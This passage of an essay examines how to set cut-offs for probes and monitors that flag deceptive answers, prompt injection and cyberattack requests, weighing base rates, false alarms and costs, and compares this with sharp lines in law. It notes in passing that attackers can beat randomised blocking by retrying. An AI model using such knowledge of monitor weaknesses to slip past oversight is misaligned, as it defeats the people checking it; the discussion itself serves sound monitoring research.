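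These rates are realistic. Alfano and colleagues' 93.1% comes from a cut-off that flags at most 5% of benign validation data, though they chose difficult benign examples, so ordinary use might set off fewer false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 text in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of the texts it flagged would be high-stakes. The probe's AUROC doesn't reflect this, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a strict cut-off either. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the detectors with the best overall rankings weren't always the best at low false-alarm rates.

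A monitor whose flags are right 1.8% of the time may still be worth running. In the example, it raises about 56 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches, so running it is worthwhile if missing a deceptive answer does more than 56 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is plausible if a flag only triggers another automatic check, and much less plausible if it closes someone's account.

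In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose a cut-off for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 ordinary requests for each attack, so one missed attack counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight.

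An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which counts a missed attack as only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, the researchers' chosen type of probe flagged 0.2% of short ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 39% of attacks spread over several messages instead of 26%. They raised the weight because the miss rates were so high, but they could not have determined the right balance between misses and false alarms by measuring the model.

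They also tried two cut-offs. The probe classified requests with very high or very low scores, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified those in between. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. This helps when the probe gives a middling score to a request that has a clear answer, but if people disagree about the request, Gemini's label is just one more judgement.

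### Sharp lines and graded responses in law

Courts also have to turn matters of degree into verdicts. In *Continuity in Morality and Law*, Segev discusses Adam Kolber's argument that legal consequences should change less abruptly. Someone who uses reasonable force in self-defence may go unpunished, while someone who uses slightly too much may get a severe sentence. A driver who falls just short of reasonable care may owe millions after an accident, while a slightly more careful driver would owe nothing. Kolber argues that the moral difference in each pair is small, so the legal difference should usually be small too.

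One reply is that the moral difference isn't small, because one act is permissible and the other is wrong. Segev rejects this reply and holds that right and wrong are matters of degree, but admits that few philosophers agree.

Segev's main objection is that there can be good reasons for a law not to follow morality closely. A speed limit punishes some people who were driving safely. A ban on "unjustified risks" would be fairer in principle, but drivers and police would find it harder to apply. If the fixed limit prevents more accidents, it may also prevent more undeserved suffering. Since the same moral concern can support either kind of law, Segev concludes that neither is better in general and that the choice depends on evidence about each law's effects.

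The severity of the penalty also matters. Segev finds a crude rule easier to justify when it leads to a small fine than when it leads to a long prison sentence. By the same reasoning, a monitor can use a low, sharp cut-off to select conversations for a second check, but it should require much stronger evidence before blocking a user. This graded response is safer than blocking each request with a probability equal to its score, because, as Kramár and colleagues warn, attackers can exploit randomness by trying again. Someone whose requests each have a 50% chance of being blocked has a 97% chance of getting at least one of five through.

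### Which choices are about values

Researchers can measure how well a probe ranks texts, whether its probabilities are calibrated and how many errors each cut-off produces. How often people misuse a model or are deceived by it is also a factual question. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and whose judgements should count when people disagree are questions of values.

Even calibration depends on whose judgements count. Suppose half the raters think a woman consented to sex with a man who lied about having HIV, and the other half think she didn't. A probe calibrated to all the raters should give a probability of 0.5 that she consented, while one calibrated only to the raters who think such a lie defeats consent should give a probability near 0. Each would be perfectly calibrated to its own group of raters, and we can't tell from the model's activations which one a company or a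 court should use.
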